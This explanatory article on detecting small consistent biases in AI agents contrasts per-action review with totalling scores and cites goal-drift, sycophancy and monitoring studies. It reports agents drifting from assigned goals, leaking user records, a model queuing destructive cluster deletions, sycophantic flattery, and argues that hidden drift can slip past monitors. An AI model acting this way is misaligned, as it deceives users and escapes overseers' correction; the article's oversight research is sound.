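# Detecting Small Consistent Biases in AI Agents That Action-by-Action Review Misses

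## What is a small consistent bias, and how does it differ from random error?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending messages and placing orders. A company may let one agent make thousands of decisions a week, and some of them will be wrong. Errors that scatter in every direction, which statisticians call *noise*, mostly offset one another, but a slight tilt in the same direction, called *bias*, adds up over many decisions. This can happen even when each decision seems acceptable on its own. Factories had quality-control methods for detecting a small bias amid much larger noise decades before there were AI agents to supervise.

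### Agents, actions and scores

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a survey of how people use the company's Claude models, counts an AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it take actions. For oversight, an *action* is one tool call (a single use of a tool) or one decision that a reviewer could approve or reject, and a *trajectory* is the ordered record of an agent's actions. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, a trajectory covers a single attempt at a task. The word can also cover many runs in sequence, and detecting a small bias usually requires that longer record, which may not exist. For the survey, Anthropic had to analyse its business customers' tool calls in isolation because it had no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions.

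*Per-action review* judges each action separately and flags it if it looks bad enough by itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has used two forms of it. By default, it used to ask the user to approve each action. Since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several subscription plans instead pass every tool call through a classifier, an automated check that blocks whatever looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. Only blocked actions count towards these limits, so an agent could make any number of slightly biased choices without getting closer to them.

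To detect a bias, someone has to give each action a *score*, a number that measures how far the action leans in the direction the reviewer cares about. Suppose a company uses a purchasing agent to order supplies, with instructions about price, quality and delivery time. Each order is scored on how far the choice favours one particular supplier beyond what those instructions support. Zero means the choice is in line with the instructions, a positive score means it leans towards the supplier, and a negative score means it leans away. This example is invented, but Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* that shopping agents in a mock store favoured products because of their position on the page.

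The scores will vary from order to order because product descriptions are vague, delivery estimates change, and a language model given the same request twice may answer differently. This variation has a standard deviation, or typical size, of σ. The agent also has a consistent bias towards the supplier of δ = 0.1σ.

A lean of 0.1σ is very small. If the scores follow a bell curve, the unbiased agent's score falls on the supplier's side of zero in 50 orders out of 100, and the leaning agent's does in 54. About 95% of the unbiased agent's scores fall between −2σ and +2σ, and about 95% of the leaning agent's fall between −1.9σ and +2.1σ. A reviewer who sees a single order, for example one with a score of +0.8σ, has almost no way to tell which agent placed it.

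The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats a measurement. Its causes may be known or unknown. Random error varies unpredictably, and its average over infinitely many repetitions is normally assumed to be zero. Both definitions apply to the purchasing agent. The calculation is the same whether the agent's bias came from training, a badly worded instruction or a supplier who has learned to write listings the agent tends to choose.

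Seeing a pattern in the error requires some knowledge of what the true value should be, as Iowa State University (2015) explains in a teaching page on measurement error. A reference weight provides this for a bathroom scale. Checking a purchasing agent requires an independent view of what its instructions support, which is much harder to get.

### Why bias outgrows noise

Write the score of the *i*-th order as xᵢ = δ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the noise in that order, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The total over n orders is

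Sₙ = nδ + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ).

The bias part is nδ, the sum of n equal contributions of δ. The noise part grows more slowly because positive and negative errors partly cancel. For two errors, the square of the sum is (e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂. If the errors are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help you guess the other, the cross term 2e₁e₂ averages zero, and the expected square is 2σ². With n errors it is nσ², so the typical size of the total is the square root of that, σ√n.

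So after n orders the bias contributes nδ and the noise about σ√n. The two are equal when n = (σ/δ)². For a bias of 0.1σ, that is after 100 orders, when each is 10σ. After 10,000 orders the bias has contributed 1,000σ and the noise about 100σ. The bias's contribution has grown from a tenth of the noise in a single order to ten times the noise in the total, although the agent has not changed.

Because of the square in that formula, halving the bias quadruples the number of orders needed to reach the crossing point, from 100 to 400, and a bias of 0.01σ needs 10,000.

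The same law applies in navigation. A vehicle that finds its position from its own motion sensors adds up their readings, including the errors. *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a U.S. Air Force Academy course page, gives the example of an accelerometer that reads 0.02 metres per second squared too high. The resulting velocity error grows in proportion to time and reaches 1.2 metres per second after a minute. Random noise in velocity, by contrast, produces a position error that typically grows only with the square root of time.

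The σ√n term holds only if the errors are independent. If one out-of-date price list affects fifty consecutive orders, the errors in those orders are in the same direction and don't cancel, so the noise in the total is larger than σ√n. A real bias then takes longer to detect, and a run of chance errors can be mistaken for one.

### False alarms, missed detections and power

A total is useful for oversight only if someone decides in advance how large it must be to count as a warning. Suppose a reviewer adds up the scores of 400 orders and raises an alarm if the sum passes a limit. The result is a *false alarm* if the reviewer raises an alarm about an unbiased agent, and a *missed detection* if the reviewer raises none about a biased agent. The check's *statistical power* is the probability that it detects a real bias, so a check with 64% power misses the bias 36% of the time.

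These figures match the purchasing agent's. Over 400 orders, an unbiased agent's total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20σ, so a limit of about 33σ gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The biased agent's total has the same standard deviation but a mean of 40σ, so it exceeds the limit 64% of the time. If 5% is too many false alarms, a reviewer can raise the limit to about 62σ, which cuts the rate to 0.1% but also lowers the chance of detecting the bias to 14%.

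Moving the limit reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the reviewer needs a less noisy score or more orders. The table shows the effect of more orders, assuming that the noise follows a bell curve, the orders are independent, and the reviewer checks the total only once, after the planned number of orders has arrived.

| Orders added up | Total from bias | Typical noise in total | Power at 5% false alarms | Power at 0.1% false alarms |
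|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1σ | 1σ | 6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10σ | 10σ | 26% | 2% |
| 400 | 40σ | 20σ | 64% | 14% |
| 900 | 90σ | 30σ | 91% | 46% |
| 2,500 | 250σ | 50σ | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 1,000σ | 100σ | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The top row is per-action review, and there the alarm sounds barely more often for the biased agent than for the unbiased one.

A check's power depends on the size of the error, so a check can be strong against one error and nearly useless against another. In a study that Anthropic commissioned for Claude Code, 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission request that had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the automated classifier blocked 89% of them. Both rates measure power against large, visible errors. The classifier's rate is good, but a buyer can't tell from it whether the classifier would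 notice an agent that picks the wrong stationery supplier in four extra orders out of every hundred.

The same point applies to how much testing an agent needs. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 test tasks, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, and warns that more mature agents may need larger tests to detect smaller effects. By the formula, a test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power needs 7 actions to detect a bias of 1σ and about 620 to detect a bias of 0.1σ.

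### When the bias begins

The bias described so far is constant. In practice, when the bias began matters because most methods compare new scores with a *baseline*, the level and spread of scores that count as normal.

A bias may be present from the first day. Deployed models often don't change after release. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied, in a comment reposted by Simon Willison, that every server loads the same model file and that the file never changes. If training gave such a model a bias towards one supplier, the bias is present in the first order and in the ten-thousandth. A baseline built from the agent's own early orders will contain the same bias, so the record will look steady. Detecting the bias requires a comparison with something outside the agent.

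A sudden shift is easier to detect, at least in principle, because the agent's behavior before and after it can be compared. Replacing the model is an obvious cause. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview version to the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that its preference for products in the bottom row of the page changed to a preference for the top row. A company that had measured its purchasing agent's choices the week before could have seen the change by comparing the new model's choices with those measurements.

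*Value drift* is a gradual change in what an agent's choices favour, away from what it was meant to favour. It can happen even if the model file never changes, because an agent also includes the software around the model, and its instructions, stored notes and the material it reads can all change from week to week. Suppliers can change some of that material. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to shopping agents, and a single round of edits raised the targeted product's market share by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the shopping agent. A supplier who kept editing could plausibly shift the purchasing agent's choices further each month without anyone changing the agent itself.

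A lean that develops gradually takes longer to show than a constant one. If the lean starts at zero and climbs evenly to 0.1σ over 10,000 orders, the accumulated bias is 500σ, half the 1,000σ that a constant lean of 0.1σ would have produced. It matches the noise only after about 3,400 orders instead of 100. A reviewer who keeps refreshing the baseline with recent orders can also miss the drift, because the baseline moves with the agent and each month looks much like the last.

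### Which harms add up

Suppose a lean of one σ costs the buyer $50 on an order. The noise then makes a typical order about $50 better or worse than it should be, a difference a manager would ignore, and the bias costs $5. Over 10,000 orders, the noise adds up to a gain or loss of roughly $5,000, while the bias adds up to a loss of $50,000.

A slightly slanted summary or product tip has little effect on any single reader, but one model may give the same slant to millions, and the effects add up. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, likewise argues that a model that nudges people towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society compared with one person doing the same. It also notes that a model's errors can compound or repeat across conversations.

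A small bias may do more harm in research, where later choices build on earlier ones. An agent that slightly favors one hypothesis when it picks experiments also shapes the results it uses to pick the next batch. A constant bias in an accelerometer has a comparable effect. The velocity error grows in proportion to time, and because position is calculated from velocity, the position error grows with the square of time. Whether bias in research agents compounds like this has to be measured, and good experiments can also pull a biased search back towards the truth.

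Some harmful actions do all their damage the first time. During one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software, and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A method that needs a hundred similar actions to detect a problem can't prevent a deletion like that, so per-action review is the right tool. Such actions are a small share of what agents do. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible.

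## Do AI agents err consistently in one direction?

Sometimes they do. The shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested clearly preferred certain positions on the page. But finding one bias in one test doesn't show how much of an agent's error is consistent in general. The most direct attempt to measure this found that models' failures on long, hard tasks are mostly inconsistent.

### How much of a model's error is bias?

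Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable AI systems are more likely to fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. A model's error is all bias if it picks the same wrong option every time, and mostly variance if it picks a different option on each attempt. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which ranges from 0, when every mistake repeats, to 1, when the mistakes have nothing in common.

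The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all recent models in summer 2025. The questions came from GPQA (hard science), MMLU (general knowledge) and a set about safety-relevant behaviour, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. The agent experiments used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and recorded which automated tests the agent's code passed in each of 30 runs.

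On every task, a model's errors were more incoherent when it reasoned more or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain the result, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

The effect of model size on error consistency varied. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but at least as inconsistent on the hardest ones, though this latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks were trained to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Making these networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance.

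Measuring bias requires a correct answer to compare against, as Hägele and colleagues point out. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could still measure how much a model's answers varied, but they could no longer clearly define bias. The same problem arises with the purchasing agent.

If training rewards something slightly different from what the developers intended, even a model that learns its training goal perfectly will be consistently off. Hägele and colleagues think their own tasks had little error of this kind, but they worry that it will dominate wherever developers specify goals badly, because other sources of error shrink as models improve. They conclude that misspecified goals deserve relatively more attention, even though the errors in their study were mostly variance.

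The study also measures bias one question at a time. A model might wrongly favour option B on one question and option D on the next, and those biases don't add up to a lean in one direction. The purchasing agent, by contrast, leans towards the same supplier in every order. If all the scores are on one scale, the average squared bias is at least the square of the lean they share. A measurement like this one therefore gives an upper limit on a shared lean, but doesn't show whether there is one.

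### When 1% of the error becomes most of it

The purchasing agent has a bias of 0.1σ per order, so its squared bias is 0.01σ² and its variance is σ². Bias therefore makes up about 1% of the squared error on each order. The other 99% is variance, so the agent would have an error-incoherence of 0.99, and its errors would look almost entirely random.

Because bias adds up faster than noise, its share of the squared error in the total rises to 50% after 100 orders, 80% after 400 and 99% after 10,000. Even if bias made up only 0.1% of the squared error on each order, it would overtake the noise in the total after about 1,000 orders, provided it always pointed the same way. We therefore can't infer much about the total error from finding that the error on a single action is mostly variance.

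This seems to conflict with the finding that errors become less consistent as agents take more actions, but the two cases differ in how the actions relate to each other. In a software task, each edit builds on the ones before, so one unlucky early step can throw off the whole run, and the next run may go wrong somewhere else. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that in software and computer-use runs, a wrong step made the next step roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Across all 2,518 runs in their collection, agents recovered from their first mistake only 30.5% of the time.

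Separate orders are closer to repeated attempts at a task. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same GPQA question. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, but bias did not change. They present averaging as a way to make a model more coherent, but it also makes a bias the answers share easier for a reviewer to see.

### Drifting away from an assigned goal

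Experiments on *goal drift*, a form of value drift, test more deliberately for directional error. Researchers give an agent a goal in its instructions, put it under pressure and record whether its choices move away from that goal.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) reported the first systematic experiments in *Technical Report*. Their agent managed a simulated stock portfolio, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails favouring the other goal, but no instruction to switch. The drift score compares a run without this pressure to a run with it. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its goal in the first run and 60% in the second, the score is 0.2.

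When the prompt stated the goal plainly, the agents drifted substantially. Over 20 runs, four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) had average scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when their assigned goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was emissions. So the direction of the error came from the pressure on the agents rather than from a fixed preference for one goal. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to ignore the competing goal completely, removed most of the drift.

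Drift returned in a harder version of the test, where the agent pursued a temporary goal for a while and then had to return to its main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought stocks as well as it did in its baseline in all 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell stocks it should have dropped. Across models, failing to sell was a bigger problem than buying the wrong stocks.

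To find out why agents drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense sentences. The agent drifted more as the amount of nonsense increased. A single filler message of the same length had much less effect. This suggests that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

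The drift score counts movement away from the goal and sets movement in the other direction to zero. Two runs of an agent with no drift will still differ slightly by chance, and some of those differences will be scored as apparent drift. Such chance differences can't explain a score above 0.5, but they would make a bias of a few percent hard to establish.

Newer models do much better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. Each model then took over a portfolio from the older GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the trading experiments. In a second simulation, where agents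 ordered the queue in an emergency room, most models recovered from the same kind of handover.

In one of the failures, most models correctly recognised that the goal had changed after a long period on the temporary goal. They put each new quarter's budget into the right stocks but never sold the old ones. A reviewer who approved or rejected each purchase would have found nothing wrong.

The clearest evidence that agents have a built-in bias in one direction comes from coding agents. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on twelve programming tasks, with a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, and code comments that argued for breaking the rule. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the two values swapped, so that any difference between the two versions would reflect the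 model's own preferences. Each condition had ten runs. When told to favour speed, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run by step 9, but it rarely broke the opposite rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 similarly leaned towards privacy and security in two of the three value pairs. Grok Code Fast 1 leaned against privacy, and in some runs sent out raw user records that it had been instructed to anonymise.

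Even a bias towards security is a departure from the agent's instructions, and other people can exploit it. Anyone able to edit the code could steer the agent by inventing a security concern.

These experiments show that agents can err in a consistent direction, sometimes severely, but they are weak evidence about a bias as small as 0.1σ. Menon and colleagues note that the right action in their simulations was always fairly clear. An agent with a slight preference will probably still get clear cases right, and the preference is more likely to matter when two suppliers are nearly tied. The samples are also small. By the usual power calculation, ten runs can reliably detect only a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger in a run's result.

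### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a deployed product involves *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

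The update generally did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the checks required for release measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the positive results and release the update. Within two days of the full release, it saw that something was wrong, and on April 28 it began to restore the previous version.

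OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this reward could push many different answers in the same direction.

A larger A/B test might not have helped, because the test measured whether users liked the answers, and a sycophantic model can do well on that. More data makes a check more sensitive to whatever it measures, so someone first has to choose the right thing to measure. The case is also an imperfect example of a small bias, because users and staff noticed the sycophancy within days.

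OpenAI's account gives no figure for how sycophantic the update was, but the company later published measurements of GPT-4o in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages resembling real conversations, GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, against 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with standard GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The GPT-4o in this comparison was the most recent version, not the one OpenAI had withdrawn, so measurable sycophancy remained after the rollback.

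Recent models are still sometimes sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026) tested for sycophancy over several turns of conversation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of 390 samples, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 53.8%. Most failures were mild. Of GPT-6 Astra's 107 failures, 87 were in the least serious grade and 12 in the most serious.

A less serious case is closer to a small bias hidden in a huge number of acceptable answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Any one mention was acceptable. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, a safety researcher asked colleagues to include the creatures in a check of verbal habits. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch.

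The counts also helped OpenAI find the cause. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward for that personality, which tended to give higher scores to answers containing creature words. The habit had also spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it had the habit too.

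### Would long-term memory make values drift?

Most of the drift experiments run within a single long session. Agents that keep notes for months could change more slowly and for longer. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal set out the argument that they will. As its memory grows, an agent moves further from the conditions its developers trained it for, and its values may shift. The developers correct only the shifts they can detect, so repeated rounds of correction gradually leave agents whose drift is hidden.

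Part of the argument borrows from thermodynamics. An agent that does exactly what it should is in a very specific state, like a hot pot in a cold room, and random changes tend to destroy specific states. Clymer and colleagues themselves raise the objection that an agent that hides bad values perfectly is also in a very specific state, so it isn't obvious why random changes should lead from the first state to the second. One possible answer is that there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. That answer would also require a path from alignment to secret misalignment along which the agent keeps performing well in training, and a tendency for training to end up in the more numerous misaligned states. Clymer and colleagues know of no tests of these claims.

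They also doubt that drift must be fast. In a simulation of 10,000 agents, they replaced every agent that drifted detectably with a new one whose traits came from the current population. This removed the fast drifters, and the share of aligned agents fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps. When the starting population contained fewer slow drifters, undetected misalignment had more time to build up. They are also optimistic because many people keep roughly the same values for a decade, and because AI labour can also be used to detect drift. But future agents may be better at hiding changes and may accumulate much longer memories. Overall, they think the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents and that it's too early to say about more powerful ones.

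An agent can have a small lean without hiding anything. If reviewers remove only the agents that make obvious mistakes, they will usually keep one that leans by 0.1σ. Drift can also produce a lean without favouring either direction. Suppose each weekly update to the purchasing agent's notes shifts its lean by 0.01σ, towards the supplier or away from it at random. After 100 updates, the lean will typically be about 0.1σ one way or the other. The next update will barely change it, so thousands of consecutive orders can lean the same way.

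*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that memory can push actions in a consistent direction. The study gave eight models notes about a user's private life, such as a dislike of waiting or a habit of buying the cheapest option, and then a professional task to which the notes were irrelevant. With notes that expressed a preference, 38% to 83% of the important settings in the agent's tool call changed for the worse compared with having no memory, depending on the model. With neutral notes, 5% to 12% did.

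Those rates are a worst case, because the researchers refined the 105 scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. When they swapped the notes between scenarios, so that the wording no longer matched the task, the effect fell to 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 41% for GPT-5.4. Ordinary memory software can make the problem worse by storing a preference without its context. For example, it may turn a note that a buyer looks for bargains on holiday into a general instruction to choose the cheapest option, which the purchasing agent would then read before every order.

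## Why does reviewing one action at a time miss it?

A purchasing agent can develop a bias from training or from a stray note in its memory. The buyer using it probably already has some review in place. In Anthropic's survey of agent use, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Such review can catch an order that is badly wrong, but a bias of 0.1σ hardly changes how many orders look badly wrong, and even a careful count of the flagged orders misses most of the evidence.

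### The power of a single check

Per-action review works like a threshold, however the reviewer reaches a verdict. Suppose the reviewer flags an order only if it scores above +3σ, a strong tilt towards the supplier. If the scores follow a bell curve, the unbiased agent exceeds this threshold in 1.35 orders per thousand. The leaning agent's scores are all 0.1σ higher, so noise above 2.9σ is enough to trigger a flag, which happens in 1.87 orders per thousand. Over 10,000 orders, the reviewer can expect about 13.5 flags from the unbiased agent and 18.7 from the leaning one.

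Investigating the flagged orders wouldn't help much, because each one from the leaning agent contains at least 2.9σ of noise and only 0.1σ of lean. An investigator will usually find a correct, ordinary explanation, such as a wrong delivery estimate.

The same threshold works well against a single large error. If an order really is 5σ too favourable to the supplier, noise would have to pull its score down by more than 2σ to hide it. That happens 2.3% of the time, so the reviewer catches about 98% of such errors.

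Quality engineers have long used this kind of rule in the *Shewhart chart*, which plots a process over time and compares each observation, on its own, with limits usually set three standard deviations (3σ) above and below normal. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the average number of observations before such a chart raises an alarm. If the process shifts and stays there, the average is about 1 for a shift of 5σ, 44 for 1σ and 155 for 0.5σ. With no shift, a false alarm comes after 370 observations on average. The same formula gives 353 for a shift of 0.1σ, so the chart would flag the leaning agent only slightly more often than an agent that doesn't lean.

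A lower threshold catches more of the lean but also flags more random variation. If the reviewer sets the threshold to flag 5% of an unbiased agent's orders, it flags 6.1% of the leaning agent's orders. Over 10,000 orders, the reviewer has to investigate about 610 flags, of which 500 would have appeared without the lean.

### What a count of flags leaves out

Counting flags would eventually reveal the bias, since the leaning agent gets 38% more of them than the unbiased agent, but it would take too many orders.

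If we measure scores in units of σ, the noise has a variance of 1. We write c for the threshold, α for the unbiased agent's flag rate and φ(c) for the height of the bell curve at the threshold. A small bias δ shifts the curve sideways by δ, which moves an area of about φ(c)δ across the threshold. The flag rate therefore rises from α to about α + φ(c)δ.

The number of orders needed to tell two agents apart depends on the square of the shift divided by the variance: if that ratio halves, the reviewer needs twice as many orders. For the full score, the shift is δ and the variance is 1, so the ratio is δ². For a flag, which is either 0 or 1, the shift is φ(c)δ and the variance is α(1 − α), so the ratio is φ(c)²δ² / [α(1 − α)]. Dividing this by δ² gives the share of the information about a small lean that survives when the reviewer keeps only the flag:

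share kept = φ(c)² / [α(1 − α)].

At three sigma, φ(c) is 0.00443 and α is 0.00135, so the share is about 1.5%. The other 98.5% is lost because a lean moves every score but changes the flag only for the few scores that were already just below the threshold. For example, orders at +2σ and −2σ are both recorded as "approved".

The table compares several thresholds. The last column gives the number of orders a reviewer needs to detect the 0.1σ lean with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing it.

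| What the reviewer records | Flag rate, unbiased agent | Flag rate, leaning agent | Information kept | Orders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full score | – | – | 100% | 1,100 |
| Whether it is above 0 | 50% | 54% | 64% | 1,700 |
| Whether it is above 1σ | 15.9% | 18.4% | 44% | 2,400 |
| Whether it is above 1.64σ | 5% | 6.1% | 22% | 4,500 |
| Whether it is above 2σ | 2.3% | 2.9% | 13% | 7,600 |
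| Whether it is above 3σ | 0.135% | 0.187% | 1.5% | 65,000 |

At 1,000 orders a week, averaging the scores takes just over a week, and tallying three-sigma flags takes about fifteen months. By the end of that time the reviewer would expect 88 flags from an unbiased agent and 121 from the leaning one, and would raise the alarm at about 103. (The formula for the share alone would suggest 74,000 orders. It is exact only for a vanishingly small lean, and a lean of 0.1σ raises the flag rate slightly more than the formula assumes.)

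Even 65,000 is optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewer knows the unbiased flag rate precisely. The biased and unbiased rates differ by only about half a flag per thousand orders. An unbiased agent whose scores vary 3.4% more than the reviewer believed would produce the same 1.87 flags per thousand as the biased one. The reviewer can't tell these two agents apart by counting flags, but can by averaging their scores, because extra noise leaves the average at zero.

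Most of the evidence for a small lean is in orders that nobody flagged, so scoring a random sample of all orders works better than counting the flags from a complete review. A buyer who properly scores one order in twenty needs about 22,000 orders to collect 1,100 scores, a third as many orders as the three-sigma tally requires. OpenAI uses similar sampling for a different purpose, to find suspicious behaviour that its first automated screen missed. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a random 5% of the activity that passes this screen gets a closer review.

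Counting flags works better than averaging scores when the harm comes from a few very bad actions, because the threshold removes noise and keeps most of the signal. If an otherwise unbiased agent makes a 5σ error in one order out of 500, its average score rises by only 0.01σ, and detecting that from the average would take about 110,000 orders. But its flag rate more than doubles, to 3.3 per thousand, and a tally would reveal that change in about 6,300 orders.

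AI developers currently tend to count flagged misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks misalignment flags from step to step as it trains a model, to spot new behaviours and old ones that have come back. The counts help OpenAI decide whether to continue, change or pause the training. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to find. A slight preference is hard to detect for a different reason, which is that it may be present in every action and still almost never produce a flag.

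### How people and models review agents now

The calculation assumes a reviewer who applies the threshold faithfully to every action. Human reviewers rarely come close to this. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are failing. But when Anthropic planted dangerous commands in an experiment, testers refused about 17% of them early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

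Overlooked orders also make a bias harder to detect by tallying flags. If a purchasing reviewer noticed only 5% of the orders that crossed the three-sigma line, and overlooked the rest at random, the tally would have to cover about 1.3 million orders instead of 65,000.

Many users don't review individual actions at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic found in its survey that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions.

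The experienced users were still paying attention. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise a programmer, but it depends on the problem being visible. The most common reasons for interrupting included missing technical context and an agent that was slow or doing too much, and a slight preference shows neither of those signs.

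Human involvement also falls as tasks get more complex. On the simplest tasks that Anthropic's business customers gave to agents, 87% of tool calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. As the number of steps grows, checking each one becomes less practical, and a small bias has more actions over which to accumulate.

The block rate of Claude Code's automated classifier stayed flat however long the session ran. In the planted-command experiment, it stopped 800 commands that the human testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. But because of its design, it has almost no chance of catching a small bias. In the version Anthropic describes, the classifier doesn't check file reads or edits to files inside the project, because users can inspect and undo those edits later. A coding agent's preference for one software library over another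 would mostly appear in such edits.

For the remaining actions, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length about any it flags. The quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of a set of overeager actions, in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. Adding the slower stage reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, the usual tradeoff when the threshold for blocking is stricter. Because the set contained only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

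OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that checking individual actions is no longer enough to track what a model is working towards when it runs for hours, days or weeks. Each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve. After pausing internal use of one such model, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and can stop the session and alert the user. In a replay of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity.

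By October 2026, OpenAI had several layers of monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, backed by human responders. The system covers all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. NDTV Profit reported that this internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes directly to the reviewer, which examines the agent's recent reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn. In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it monitors all its internal deployments that use tools.

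This is far more thorough than a person clicking "approve". But the reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations, and a purchasing agent that slightly favours one supplier does none of these things. Reading a whole session also doesn't add up evidence across sessions. Suppose each session contains 25 orders and the monitor, unusually, totals their scores. The lean adds 2.5σ to a session's total and the noise is about 5σ, so the shift is half a standard deviation. By the textbook's figures, a three-sigma rule would take 155 sessions on average to raise an alarm, or about 3,900 orders. That is a large improvement on judging orders singly, and all of it comes from totalling the scores.

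### Where per-action review does better

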